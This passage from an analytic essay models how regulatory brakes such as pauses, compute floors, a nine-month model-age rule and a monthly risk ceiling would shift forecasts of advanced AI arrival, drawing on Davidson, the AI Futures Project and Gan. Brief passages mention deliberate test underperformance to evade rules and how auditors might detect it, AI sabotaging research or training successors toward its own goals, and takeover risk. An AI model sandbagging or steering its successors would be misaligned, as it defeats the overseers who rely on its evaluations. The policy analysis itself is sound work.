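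The two models also give different forecasts partway through the climb. If capability is at 0.8 in year 4 and nobody has imposed a brake, the chance of one under the calendar hazard has dropped to about 10%, because only one year of exposure is left, and the mean arrival date is about 5.5. Under the per-month trigger the chance is still 39%, because the trigger has only just become live, and the mean is still 7.0. A forecaster who used the calendar hazard when the per-month trigger was correct would mistakenly treat four years without a brake as good evidence that none is coming.

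### Changing one assumption at a time

The table changes one feature of the five-year case in each row. The median is year 5 in every row.

| Illustrative change | Mean | 80th percentile | 90th percentile | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.0 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 0% |
| Brake halves speed instead of stopping progress | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 0% |
| Brake cuts speed to a tenth | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 0% |
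| One brake in five is permanent | infinite | 9.8 | 18.5 | 8% |
| Every brake is permanent | infinite | never | never | 39% |
| Heavy-tailed pauses, same average length | 7.0 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 0% |
| Trigger can fire again | 7.5 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 0% |
| Rest of the climb takes no time after release | 6.8 | 7.9 | 11.3 | 0% |

To model a brake that slows progress without stopping it, a modeller adds up progress at whatever speed applies at the time. *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015) does this for computer tasks that run at a varying speed and finish when the accumulated work reaches a set total. For capability, the arrival date is when accumulated progress reaches 1. A brake that halves speed over the last fifth of progress can delay arrival by at most a year, because that fifth takes two years at half speed instead of one. It therefore has little effect on the late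 tail, even if the law stays in force for decades.

A rule that sounds strict may also slow progress less than its wording suggests. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the takeoff period lasts 18 months when a lab spends half its computing power on capability research. If the lab spends a constant share *x* instead, the period lasts *T(x)* months, where

$$e^{\gamma T(x)} = 1 + \left(\frac{0.5}{x}\right)^{1/2}\left(e^{18\gamma} - 1\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\ln 2}{12}.$$

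Halving the research share to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22.1. Research pace depends on the square root of research compute, so halving that compute cuts the pace at a given capability by only about 29%. Total compute also keeps growing, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later level. By the same formula, doubling the takeoff period to 36 months would require cutting the research share from 50% to about 3.4%. These are scenario figures, because Gan assumed the growth rate and the square root rather than estimating them from data. A modeller who assumes that halving research compute halves research speed will overstate the delay several times over.

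A brake can also be partial because it binds only some developers. Suppose a second developer is always one year behind the first and no government restrains it. One of them then reaches the milestone by year 6, however long the leader's pause lasts, and the mean arrival date is only about year 5.4. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that halts, because it has been learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. A national brake may therefore have a large effect on which developer arrives first but little effect on the arrival date.

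If every brake is permanent, 39% of futures never reach the milestone. These futures have no arrival date, which makes the mean useless. The LessWrong post *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* points out that any chance of AGI never arriving, for example because of an indefinite ban, makes the expected arrival date infinite or undefined.

Even a small non-arriving share also has a strong effect on the late percentiles. If one brake in five is permanent, the 90th percentile moves from year 11.8 to year 18.5, and if one in four is permanent, it moves to about year 31. At 25.4%, more than a tenth of all futures have no arrival, so the 90th percentile no longer exists. A forecaster who can't say whether a fifth or a quarter of brakes would be permanent can't give a meaningful 90th percentile and should say so.

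**Pauses of heavy-tailed length.** If pause lengths are exponentially distributed with an average of five years, a pause that has already lasted five years can still be expected to last five more. Political restrictions may not behave like this. Some lapse within months, while others acquire an agency, a budget and a constituency, and become harder to remove the longer they last. The table represents this with a heavy-tailed distribution that has the same five-year average, in which the chance that a pause lasts more than *d* years is $(1 + d/2.5)^{-1.5}$. Half of these pauses end within about 1.5 years, compared with 3.5 years for exponential pauses, but one that has already lasted five years can be expected to last another 15.

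Heavy-tailed pauses move the 90th percentile earlier, to year 8.7, because most of them are short. They move the 99th percentile later, from about year 23 to about year 31. Someone who looked only at the 90th percentile would wrongly conclude that heavy-tailed pauses speed AI up. With a slightly heavier tail (an exponent of 1 or less instead of 1.5), the mean arrival date would be infinite even though every pause eventually ended.

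A brake can fire more than once, because ending a pause doesn't remove the reasons for another. Research on dangerous viruses was paused twice in under three years. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that experiments enabling the H5N1 flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research in 2012. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for a wider set of experiments, covering influenza, SARS and MERS.

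If the trigger in the five-year case can fire again whenever progress is moving through the last fifth, about 9% of futures have two or more pauses. The average number of pauses rises from 0.39 to 0.5, the mean arrival date to 7.5 years and the 90th percentile to 13.7 years. The chance of arriving on time stays at 61%, because the extra pauses only affect futures that have already had one.

This calculation assumes that capability picks up where it left off after a pause. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007) distinguishes this rule, "resume", from "restart", under which a failed computer job has to begin again. Most proposed AI pauses follow the resume rule, because the models, code and trained staff all survive. A brake that forced developers to delete models and disband teams would fall between the two, and each time it was triggered it would delay arrival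 by more than the length of the pause.

**Faster progress after release.** Chips that accumulate during a pause can speed up progress when it ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time a follower would need to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.74 months after two years. In the five-year case, this has a limited effect on arrival dates because a brake in the last fifth of the climb leaves, on average, only about half a year of climbing to speed up. Even if that half-year took no time after release, the mean would fall only from 7.0 to 6.8 and the 90th percentile from 11.8 to 11.3.

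Faster progress after release could shorten the delay much more with the calendar hazard. When one of its brakes begins, 2.7 years of progress remain on average, and if that progress happened instantly after release, the mean arrival time would fall from 7.0 to 5.9 years. The two kinds of brake therefore no longer give the same arrival dates, as they did when progress resumed at its old speed.

### Fast worlds and slow worlds

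A forecaster who doesn't know the speed of progress has to average the chance of arrival by each date across several possible paths. The per-month trigger fires more often on slower paths. With equal weight on climbs of 2, 5 and 10 years and the same five-year average pause, it adds about 0.9, 2.0 and 3.2 years to the average arrival dates of the three paths. Just over half of the total added delay falls on the slowest path.

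| Illustrative mix of 2-, 5- and 10-year climbs | No brake | Per-month trigger | Per-step trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by year 2 | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| 25th percentile | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Median | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 80th percentile | 10.0 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| 90th percentile | 10.0 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Mean | 5.7 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

The per-month trigger moves the 90th percentile five years later and leaves the 25th percentile and the median unchanged. The median only just holds, because AI has arrived by year 5 in 50.2% of futures, and a smoother mix of speeds would move it a little. The per-step trigger has almost the same mean, but it moves the 25th percentile from year 2 to year 4.3 because it fires in 39% of cases at any speed, including in fast worlds. For anyone mainly worried about AI arriving within a few years, the per-step trigger offers some extra time, while the per-month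 trigger offers very little.

Whether slow worlds produce more brakes is uncertain, and *Broad Timelines* gives reasons on both sides. According to the essay, if transformative AI comes only in 2035, unemployment may have reached double digits by then, and the range of politically acceptable AI regulation will probably look very different. That supports a trigger that builds up with time. But the essay also warns that people who worry about AI risk may have lost influence by then, because many years will have passed without the effects they warned of. In that case, the hazard of a brake at a given capability level would be lower in slow worlds, and the tail would stretch less than the table shows.

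### When there is no pile-up

A brake can fire often and still leave little probability just below the milestone, for example if it fires early. If the trigger in the five-year case were active only in the first fifth of the climb, it would still fire 39% of the time and give the same arrival dates. But at year 5 only about 7% of the probability would lie between 0.8 and 1, in futures where a short pause had ended and progress had nearly caught up. The rest would be lower. A law triggered by the first widely used chatbots would produce this pattern.

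A weak brake causes only a temporary pile-up. If the brake halves speed, 39% of futures are still in the last fifth at year 5, as before, but all of them reach the milestone by year 6.

Third, capability can cross the band before anyone enforces the brake. With the eight-month lag, only 15% of five-year climbs are braked in time, and the 90th percentile falls from 11.8 to 7.1. That 15% gets stuck higher up, between about 0.93 and 1, because capability keeps rising while officials prepare. Slow enforcement therefore makes the pile-up smaller and moves it closer to the milestone. On the two-year climb, no brake takes effect in time, so there is no pile-up.

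A trigger might have much less time to act if AI speeds up its own development. In Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence comes 72 years after AGI without feedback from AI to AI research, 2.7 years after with moderately strong feedback, and 0.45 years (about five months) after with the strongest. If a trigger with a hazard of 0.5 a year becomes live at AGI, it fires before superintelligence in about 74% of cases when the gap is 2.7 years and in about 20% when the gap is 0.45 years. With the eight-month lag, the brake takes effect before superintelligence in about 64% of cases for the longer gap and in none for the shorter. These percentages combine Burtsev's illustrative settings with an invented hazard.

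### Which numbers to report

In the five-year case, a brake that stops fewer than half of the futures leaves the median at year 5, whether it is brief, long or permanent. Once the chance of a brake passes one half, the median can move abruptly. If every brake were permanent, raising the chance from 49% to 51% would move the median from year 5 to never.

A single date can also mislead in published forecasts that have no policy trigger. *Broad Timelines* describes when Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentile range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A reader told only "2030" would miss a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than two decades. Uncertainty about the technology alone can produce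 a tail this long, so the tail is not in itself evidence that a forecaster expects regulation. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Kokotajlo, now leaves regulation out of its forecasts.

The mean is a poor replacement for the median. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey asked one group how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years.

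Excluding futures with no arrival makes the mean finite again, but it can make AI progress look faster when it is expected to be slower. When one brake in five becomes permanent in the five-year case, the mean among the remaining futures falls from 7.0 to 6.7 and their 90th percentile falls from 11.8 to 11.1, because some of the longest delays have dropped out of the sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 is conditional in the same way, so a panel that grew more confident in a permanent ban could report an earlier year.

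Adamczewski advises against reducing a forecast to its 50% year and suggests giving the 20% and 80% points. That is a good minimum for a model with a triggered brake, since the brake moves the 80th percentile in most of the cases above. The forecast should also include the 90th percentile, counted over all futures, including those with no arrival, because permanent and repeated brakes have most of their effect there. It should also include the non-arriving share, or in practice the chance of no arrival by a stated year such as 2100, since nobody can observe "never". For the mix of three speeds with the per-month trigger, the 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% points are years 2, 5, 11.5 and 15, and the non-arriving share is zero. Without the brake, the same points are years 2, 5, 10 and 10.

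## Two takeoff models that change course at a capability milestone

Two published models of AI takeoff change their settings when AI reaches a given level of capability, which is the mechanism a triggered brake needs. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing part of human intellectual work to doing all of it, and then possibly far more. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, progress speeds up after the milestone because investors and governments realise what AI is worth and spend more on it. In simulations that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, progress slows because the US government limits how AI companies may use their computers.

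### Davidson's wake-up

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counted a task only if AI could "readily" do it, meaning firms would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could finish adapting within a year.

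His scale for capability is effective compute, the amount of calculation in the largest training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Effective compute *E* is the product of algorithm quality *A*, the calculations that a dollar of hardware buys *H*, and the dollars spent on the largest run *D*. The yearly growth rates, written *g*, therefore add up:

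$$E = A \times H \times D, \qquad g_E = g_A + g_H + g_D.$$

Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

The wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. AI investment at the time was tens of billions of dollars a year, but Davidson believed AI could add tens of trillions to the world economy even before it could do everything as well as people. He expected governments, technology companies and armed forces to raise investment as fast as they could once they grasped this. He thought impressive demonstrations would probably persuade them long before AI produced that much value, so the threshold is based on what AI can readily automate rather than how widely it is used.

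| Input | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| People and equipment in hardware research | about 4% a year | about 17% a year |
| People in software research | about 20% a year | about 25% a year |
| Share of the world's computing power in the largest training run | none, from 2030 on | about threefold a year, up to a ceiling |

In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls such figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For example, he guessed that the world could expand chip production by 22% a year after a wake-up, based on the chipmaker TSMC's revenue growth, munitions output in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

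These changes take effect at different speeds. Adding software researchers raises the growth of algorithm quality only from about 25% to 31% a year. Hardware improves with cumulative research spending, which responds slowly. If growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative spending takes about eight years to exceed 10% a year. Nearly all of the early acceleration therefore comes from companies putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Davidson describes that rise as threefold a year but gives its growth rate as 72%, which is closer to a doubling. The longer report uses 75% in its summary, and his estimate of the overall speed fits the lower figures.

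With his best-guess settings, the takeoff lasts about five years. Across 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn settings, the median length was 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5. The median year for full automation was 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical guide to the same model, gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045.

Those dates are now outdated. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data. Epoch AI, a research institute that programmed Davidson's model, has since built another model, GATE, around a feedback loop between investment and automation.

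Davidson also tested which settings most affect the length of the takeoff. The compute needed for full automation ranked first and the gap between 20% and 100% second, followed by five settings that govern research productivity, automation and the use of extra computing time. The wake-up threshold is not among these seven, but that is only weak evidence that it is unimportant. Davidson measured takeoff from the 20% mark, and with a threshold of 6% the wake-up has already happened by then. The threshold could still matter a good deal for the arrival date.

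### Turning the wake-up into a brake

To get a brake from the same model, a modeller would change the growth of the chip share. Spending on the largest run is the world's spending on computing, *W*, times the share *m* that goes into that run, so $g_D = g_W + g_m$. Let *u* be the share of tasks that AI can automate, and add a second threshold $u_B$ at which governments act:

$$g_m(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & u < 0.06 \\ 0.75 & 0.06 \le u < u_B \\ -b & u \ge u_B. \end{cases}$$

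The middle line represents Davidson's wake-up, which lasts until the share reaches its ceiling of about 10% of the world's computing power. The last line represents an invented brake of strength *b*. When *b* is zero, companies may not raise the share further.

After the wake-up, algorithm quality grows at about 31% a year, hardware at about 25%, world spending at 22% and the share at 75%. These continuous rates add up to 153%, so effective compute multiplies by about 4.6 each year. Freezing the share lowers the total to 78%, and effective compute then multiplies by about 2.2 each year. To hold effective compute constant, a government would have to cut the share by more than half every year, because the other three factors would keep growing.

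The freeze lengthens the takeoff by less than the drop in speed suggests. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out AI's own contribution to research, AI needs four factors of ten. The rising share supplies one and the other three take about 2.5 years each, so the takeoff lasts about eight years. If the share never rises, all four factors take 2.5 years each and the takeoff lasts ten years. A freeze also only postpones the gain from the share. If the government lifted the freeze, companies could make up a missing factor of ten in about three years.

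A ban on using AI in AI research would be a stronger brake. In Davidson's full simulation, takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI automation and five years with it, because AI that automates research speeds up the arrival of better AI. By that estimate, the ban could add up to seven years, though the real figure would be lower because the 12-year run also removes AI from the rest of the economy.

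Davidson counted governments and armed forces among the actors that wake up, and assumed they would all spend more. He did not adjust his probabilities for an unusually large effort to slow AI down, and he called his investment assumptions "hacky". But the same evidence that persuades investors AI will soon be enormously valuable could also persuade legislators it will soon be dangerous. If a model included both responses, its results would depend on which came first. If spending rose first, AI would pass through the later capability levels faster, and a brake that builds up month by month would have less time to take effect.

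### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model also uses effective compute, but it uses AI's performance on coding tasks to estimate how much of it AI needs. The model has three stages.

The first ends with the Automated Coder. The modellers start from the trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. They guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and extend the trend to that point. They then adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for the possibility that each doubling is easier than the one before.

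The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research alone. In the third stage, AI improves itself, surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and may reach superintelligence. The modellers define superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

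Progress in algorithm quality follows an equation that economists use for research in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\,1-\beta} \times R, \qquad R = \text{research taste} \times \text{experiments run per month}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means that further improvements are harder to find. Progress speeds up by itself if better AI raises research taste faster than $\beta$ raises the difficulty. Once AI writes all the code, coding faster doesn't let companies run many more experiments, and computing power becomes the main limit. A rule about computing power therefore strongly affects progress in this model after the Automated Coder arrives.

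Few of these settings come directly from data. The modellers say that some have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for the date of the Automated Coder. With his colleague Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production.

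The date of the Automated Coder is also uncertain. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a single setting, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move it from 2028 to 2049. A rule triggered by the Automated Coder handles this uncertainty better than a rule with a fixed date. If the milestone arrives two decades later than expected, the rule takes effect then, whereas a law written to take effect in 2028 would slow AI long before lawmakers thought necessary.

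### Compute floors from the Automated Coder onwards

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for American regulation: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for approved uses, a limit on which AI models may do AI research, and a ceiling on monthly risk. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project sees domestic rules as a possible first step towards Plan A, its proposal for an international agreement.

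In the simulation, the minimum shares, or compute floors, require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. The remaining 5% can go to making AI more capable, which covers training, experiments and running AI researchers.

The customer floor lets companies keep earning money, but a company could use it to get around the rule, such as by paying another firm to generate training data with the company's AI and send it back. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. A customer floor of 100% amounts to a pause.

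The safety floor relies on publication because the group doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research. An auditor would check that a company has published its work instead of judging its purpose. A company that spent this 25% of its computing power on capabilities would pay for all of it and give its rivals the results. The published research would still advance capabilities somewhat. The simulation assumes it adds as much as another 5% of computing power would, bringing the effective share for capability research to 10%.

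The simulated shares stay constant after the Automated Coder arrives. Under the proposal, the government would instead measure AI capability, perhaps with a broad index of test results, and adjust the floors in response. Both the starting point and the strength of the brake would then depend on capability. This would also give companies a reason to make their AI do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the test tasks and searching the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

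Most of the time that a constant share buys comes at relatively low capability levels, according to the AI Futures Project. The reason is that a roughly constant share cuts the speed of progress by a roughly constant factor. If *v(c)* is the speed at capability *c* and the rule multiplies it by *k*, the extra time spent crossing a small interval *dc* is

$$\left(\frac{1}{k} - 1\right)\frac{dc}{v(c)},$$

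which is largest where progress was already slow. On the accelerating 18-month path from the earlier examples, a rule that halves the speed everywhere adds 15 months to the first half of the capability range and only three to the second. The group considers this the wrong way round, because it expects the greatest danger late in the takeoff, when extra time would also be more useful, as more capable AI could help with safety research.

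Gan's illustrative formula for the takeoff period, though from a different model, suggests how large the delay could be. Cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from half to 5% lengthens the 18-month takeoff to about 33 months. If leakage raises the effective share to 10%, the takeoff lasts about 28 months, so the assumed leakage removes about a third of the delay.

### The nine-month rule

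The alternative to compute floors would let companies use AI to conduct or assist AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. In AI Futures Project modelling, progress under this rule is faster than under the floors at low capability levels and slower at high ones. The rule also has a larger effect when the takeoff is fast.

A toy equation shows why. Let *x* stand for how useful AI is for AI research, and suppose that *x* improves at a rate proportional to the usefulness of the AI doing the research. Without the rule, *x* grows exponentially at a rate *r*. With the rule, the research depends on the AI of $\tau$ years ago, so

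$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x(t-\tau), \qquad \text{which settles into growth at a rate } g \text{ where } g = r\,e^{-g\tau}.$$

When $\tau$ is 0.75 years, the rule lengthens a 12-month doubling time for *x* to about 17 months, a slowdown by a factor of 1.4. It lengthens a three-month doubling time to about seven months, a slowdown by a factor of 2.4. A constant compute share lowers *r* by the same proportion in both cases, so it slows both by the same factor.

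The age rule therefore tightens as progress speeds up, without anyone having to measure capability or revise a number. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule, because on their view it would change little. The rule would also tend to make new models public before companies could use them for research, which gives society more warning. It would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to serve the AI's own goals.

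The restriction would be hard to enforce. Auditors would have to decide whether what an AI model is doing counts as AI research, and any exceptions for safety work would create loopholes. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post added that it is difficult to say when training ends, since developers can keep adjusting a model after its main training run. The commenter also worried that capabilities would build up during the nine months without feedback from real use on whether the AI behaves as intended.

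### Starting earlier or later

The AI Futures Project also simulated the compute floors with different start dates and kept them in force indefinitely. Starting the floors earlier delays the Automated Coder but lengthens the takeoff less than starting them later does. One likely reason is that chips keep accumulating during the delay, so companies enter the takeoff with more computing power. Gan's formula gives the same result, because the pace of research at any fixed capability doubles every 12 months. The table uses that formula with an effective research share of 10%, and counts months from when the Automated Coder would arrive without floors.

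| Illustrative case | Automated Coder arrives | Length of takeoff | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floors | month 0 | 18.0 months | month 18.0 |
| Floors from the Automated Coder | month 0 | 28.2 months | month 28.2 |
| Floors from eight months after it | month 0 | 25.5 months | month 25.5 |
| Floors early enough to delay it by a year | month 12 | 19.3 months | month 31.3 |

The early start gives the latest finish, but almost all of its delay comes before the Automated Coder, and the takeoff is only about a month longer than with no floors. Someone who mainly fears misuse of AI slightly better than today's would prefer the extra year before the Automated Coder, while someone who fears losing control of self-improving AI would prefer ten more months of takeoff.

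The group is confident that aggressive limits would be good at roughly the Automated Coder stage. Its members' median dates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about imposing aggressive limits now, which some clearly favour and others expect to bring little or no benefit, but all support trying moderate limits immediately.

Assuming that the rule lasts indefinitely is also a simplification. The group estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. It concludes that domestic rules can delay AI progress by at most a year or so unless China also regulates, since the US could speed up again to stay ahead. The simulated curves therefore show how American companies would progress if the rule never ended, which could be much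 slower than AI progress worldwide.

### The chance that anyone throws the switch

In Davidson's model, the wake-up happens in every simulated world that reaches the 6% threshold, and in the AI Futures runs every simulated government imposes its rule on schedule. Neither model includes a chance that the change of course fails, so the delays they give apply only if the policy succeeds.

The AI Futures Project warns that a plan to wait for the Automated Coder might never produce a brake. The government could change its mind, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that the Automated Coder has arrived. Disagreement is likely because the group defines the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Outsiders can't observe that preference, and a company facing tight limits would have little reason to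 announce it.

The group also believes the US government could order companies to slow down today with little preparation. One reader disputed this, arguing that no existing statute mentions allocating computing power and that the Defense Production Act, an emergency law on industrial supply, exists to make factories produce more, not less. Another replied that the government had already been directing AI companies without a specific law. A third pointed out that outside auditors currently enter AI companies by invitation, so a company could withdraw their access just when an audit began to restrict its training. These comments don't settle the legal question, but a forecaster would have to take a view on it before using the simulated delays.

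The missing term can have a large effect. In the 18-month takeoff, floors that start at the Automated Coder add 10.2 months. If the Automated Coder only makes a brake possible, and the government then imposes the floors with a hazard of 0.5 a year, the takeoff ends before the government acts in about 47% of cases. In many of the others, the government acts late. The average delay drops to about 3.7 months, or about 1.6 months if the floors also take eight months to come into force after the decision. A trial run before the milestone, such as the safety floor of 5% to 20% that the group wants companies and the government to test now, could restore some of the lost delay by shortening the time between decision and enforcement.

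## A ceiling on monthly risk, which brakes harder as capability rises

Compute floors and the nine-month rule limit how fast companies develop AI, but speed matters mainly because of the danger that comes with it. The AI Futures Project's ideal rule, if a government could run it well, would limit the danger directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's monthly chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would forbid any company to exceed a set ceiling, such as 1%. Companies far below the ceiling could develop AI as fast as they liked, but would have to slow down or make their systems safer once they reached it.

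Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned this proposal into equations in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The equations show when such a brake starts, how hard it brakes and how far it moves the arrival date.

### The 1% proposal

Under the AI Futures Project plan, several independent assessors would have the same access to each company as its employees do. They would forecast the company's risk over an upcoming period, because a review afterward is useless if the first failure is irreversible. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

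The 1% comes from the group's illustrative example. In it, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. A risk ceiling cuts that to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. A 40% chance corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 0.51, or 0.95% a month for each of three companies over 18 months. If the ceiling stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same 40% would allow only about 0.57% a month. The group would set the maximum above the average because it expects the early months to be safer than the late ones. It concedes that even 1% is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour.

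Because the ceiling applies to risk, a company can loosen its own brake by reducing risk, without slowing down. It could switch to AI methods that are ten times less efficient but safer, or withdraw a model that staff had caught trying to shape its successor's goals. Under a compute floor, neither step would loosen the brake.

### Gan's equations

Gan models one lab during the takeoff period, so the capability index *c* runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff. The lab has computing power *K*, which doubles every six months. It gives a share *x* to capability research and a share *s* to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Capability grows at the rate

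$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \phi(c)\,\sqrt{xK}.$$

Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff comes from this square root. The factor $\phi(c)$ represents AI's help with AI research and is ten times larger at the end of the takeoff than at the start. At full speed, *x* is 50% and *s* is 5%, which produces the accelerating 18-month path that the earlier examples used in rounded form.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge *S*:

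$$\frac{dS}{dt} = p \times 0.086 \times y(s), \qquad y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{s/0.05}.$$

Here *p* is the productivity of safety research, scaled so that Gan's assumed value is 1. When *p* = 1 and safety research gets the usual 5% of a lab's computing power, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so a lab that moved all its computing power to safety research would use 20 times as much for it but learn only 2.74 times as fast.

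The hazard rate of catastrophe, per month, is

$$h(t) = \left[q(c) + k(c)\,\frac{dc}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

The first term, *q(c)*, is state hazard, the danger of operating a model of that capability. The second is step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger one. Every 0.69 added to safety knowledge, *S*, halves both. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from about 0.005 at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 at the end, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

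The ceiling *h\** is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Whenever full speed would break it, the lab slows just enough to comply and moves the computing power this frees into safety research. Setting *h* equal to *h\** and solving for speed gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{h^*\,e^{S} - q(c)}{k(c)}.$$

This trigger function sets the strength of the brake. Higher capability raises *q* and *k*, which lowers the permitted speed, but more safety knowledge raises that speed. The brake fails if state hazard alone exceeds the ceiling, because the formula then gives a negative speed and even a lab that stops completely is over the limit.

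### Where the ceiling adds time

In Gan's scenario, the ceiling starts to bind at month 13.1, when capability is about 0.35, and delays arrival from month 18 to month 30. Gan chose the ceiling to produce this one-year delay, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up with a halted US. The length of the delay is therefore an assumption, but the model determines how the delay is spread over the capability range.

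The table gives the months the lab spends in each fifth of the range, calculated from Gan's equations. The last column is for a fixed research share of 7.7%, which is Gan's version of compute floors. With that share, the takeoff also ends at month 30.

| Capability range | Full speed | Risk ceiling | Fixed 7.7% research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 18.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
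| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

The fixed share adds almost nine of its 12 extra months in the first fifth of the capability range. The ceiling adds no time there, and nearly all of its delay comes above a capability of 0.4. Compared with the full-speed path at the same capability, the ceiling cuts speed by about 60% at the halfway point, 80% at 0.8 and almost 90% just before the milestone.

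With the ceiling in place, capability climbs at a nearly steady rate of a little under 0.04 a month, instead of accelerating to the end. Once most of the research computing power has moved to safety, safety knowledge grows by about 0.18 a month, and capability can rise only as fast as that extra protection offsets the extra danger.

The ceiling produces the same pile-up just below the milestone as the invented brake in earlier examples. The lab spends about seven times as long in the last fifth as it would without the brake. The delay depends heavily on which milestone is being forecast. It is about 1.5 months at 0.5, 7.6 months at 0.8 and 12 months at 1.

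A year of delay under this rule lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 64.5%, because the lab spends almost 17 months at the ceiling. At a monthly hazard of 0.0492, those months add about 0.83 to the 0.20 accumulated before the ceiling applied. A cap on monthly risk limits the total only loosely. A lab could spend thirty months at Gan's ceiling without breaking the rule and face a cumulative 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would bound the total directly.

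### How productive safety research has to be

A regulator who wants both the ceiling and a one-year limit on delay is making two promises, and Gan works out when they are compatible. By the end of the takeoff, the most capable model has an unprotected state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge has to reduce it by that factor:

$$S \ge \ln\frac{2.82}{0.0492} \approx 4.05.$$

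That is about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power in safety research, the lab gains at most 0.236 of knowledge a month, so one halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The takeoff may last at most 30, the 18 months at full speed plus the year of permitted delay. At a productivity *p*, the minimum time becomes 17.2/*p*, so

$$\frac{17.2}{p} \le 30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \ge 0.57.$$

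If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no allocation of computing power can keep both promises. Reordering the work doesn't help, because the lab still needs the same knowledge and can't produce it any faster. Even a productivity of 0.57 doesn't guarantee success for the regulator, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing AI and ignores step hazard. Gan repeated the calculation with a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed, and the minimum fell only to 0.50.

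### Learning first and catching up with a smaller share

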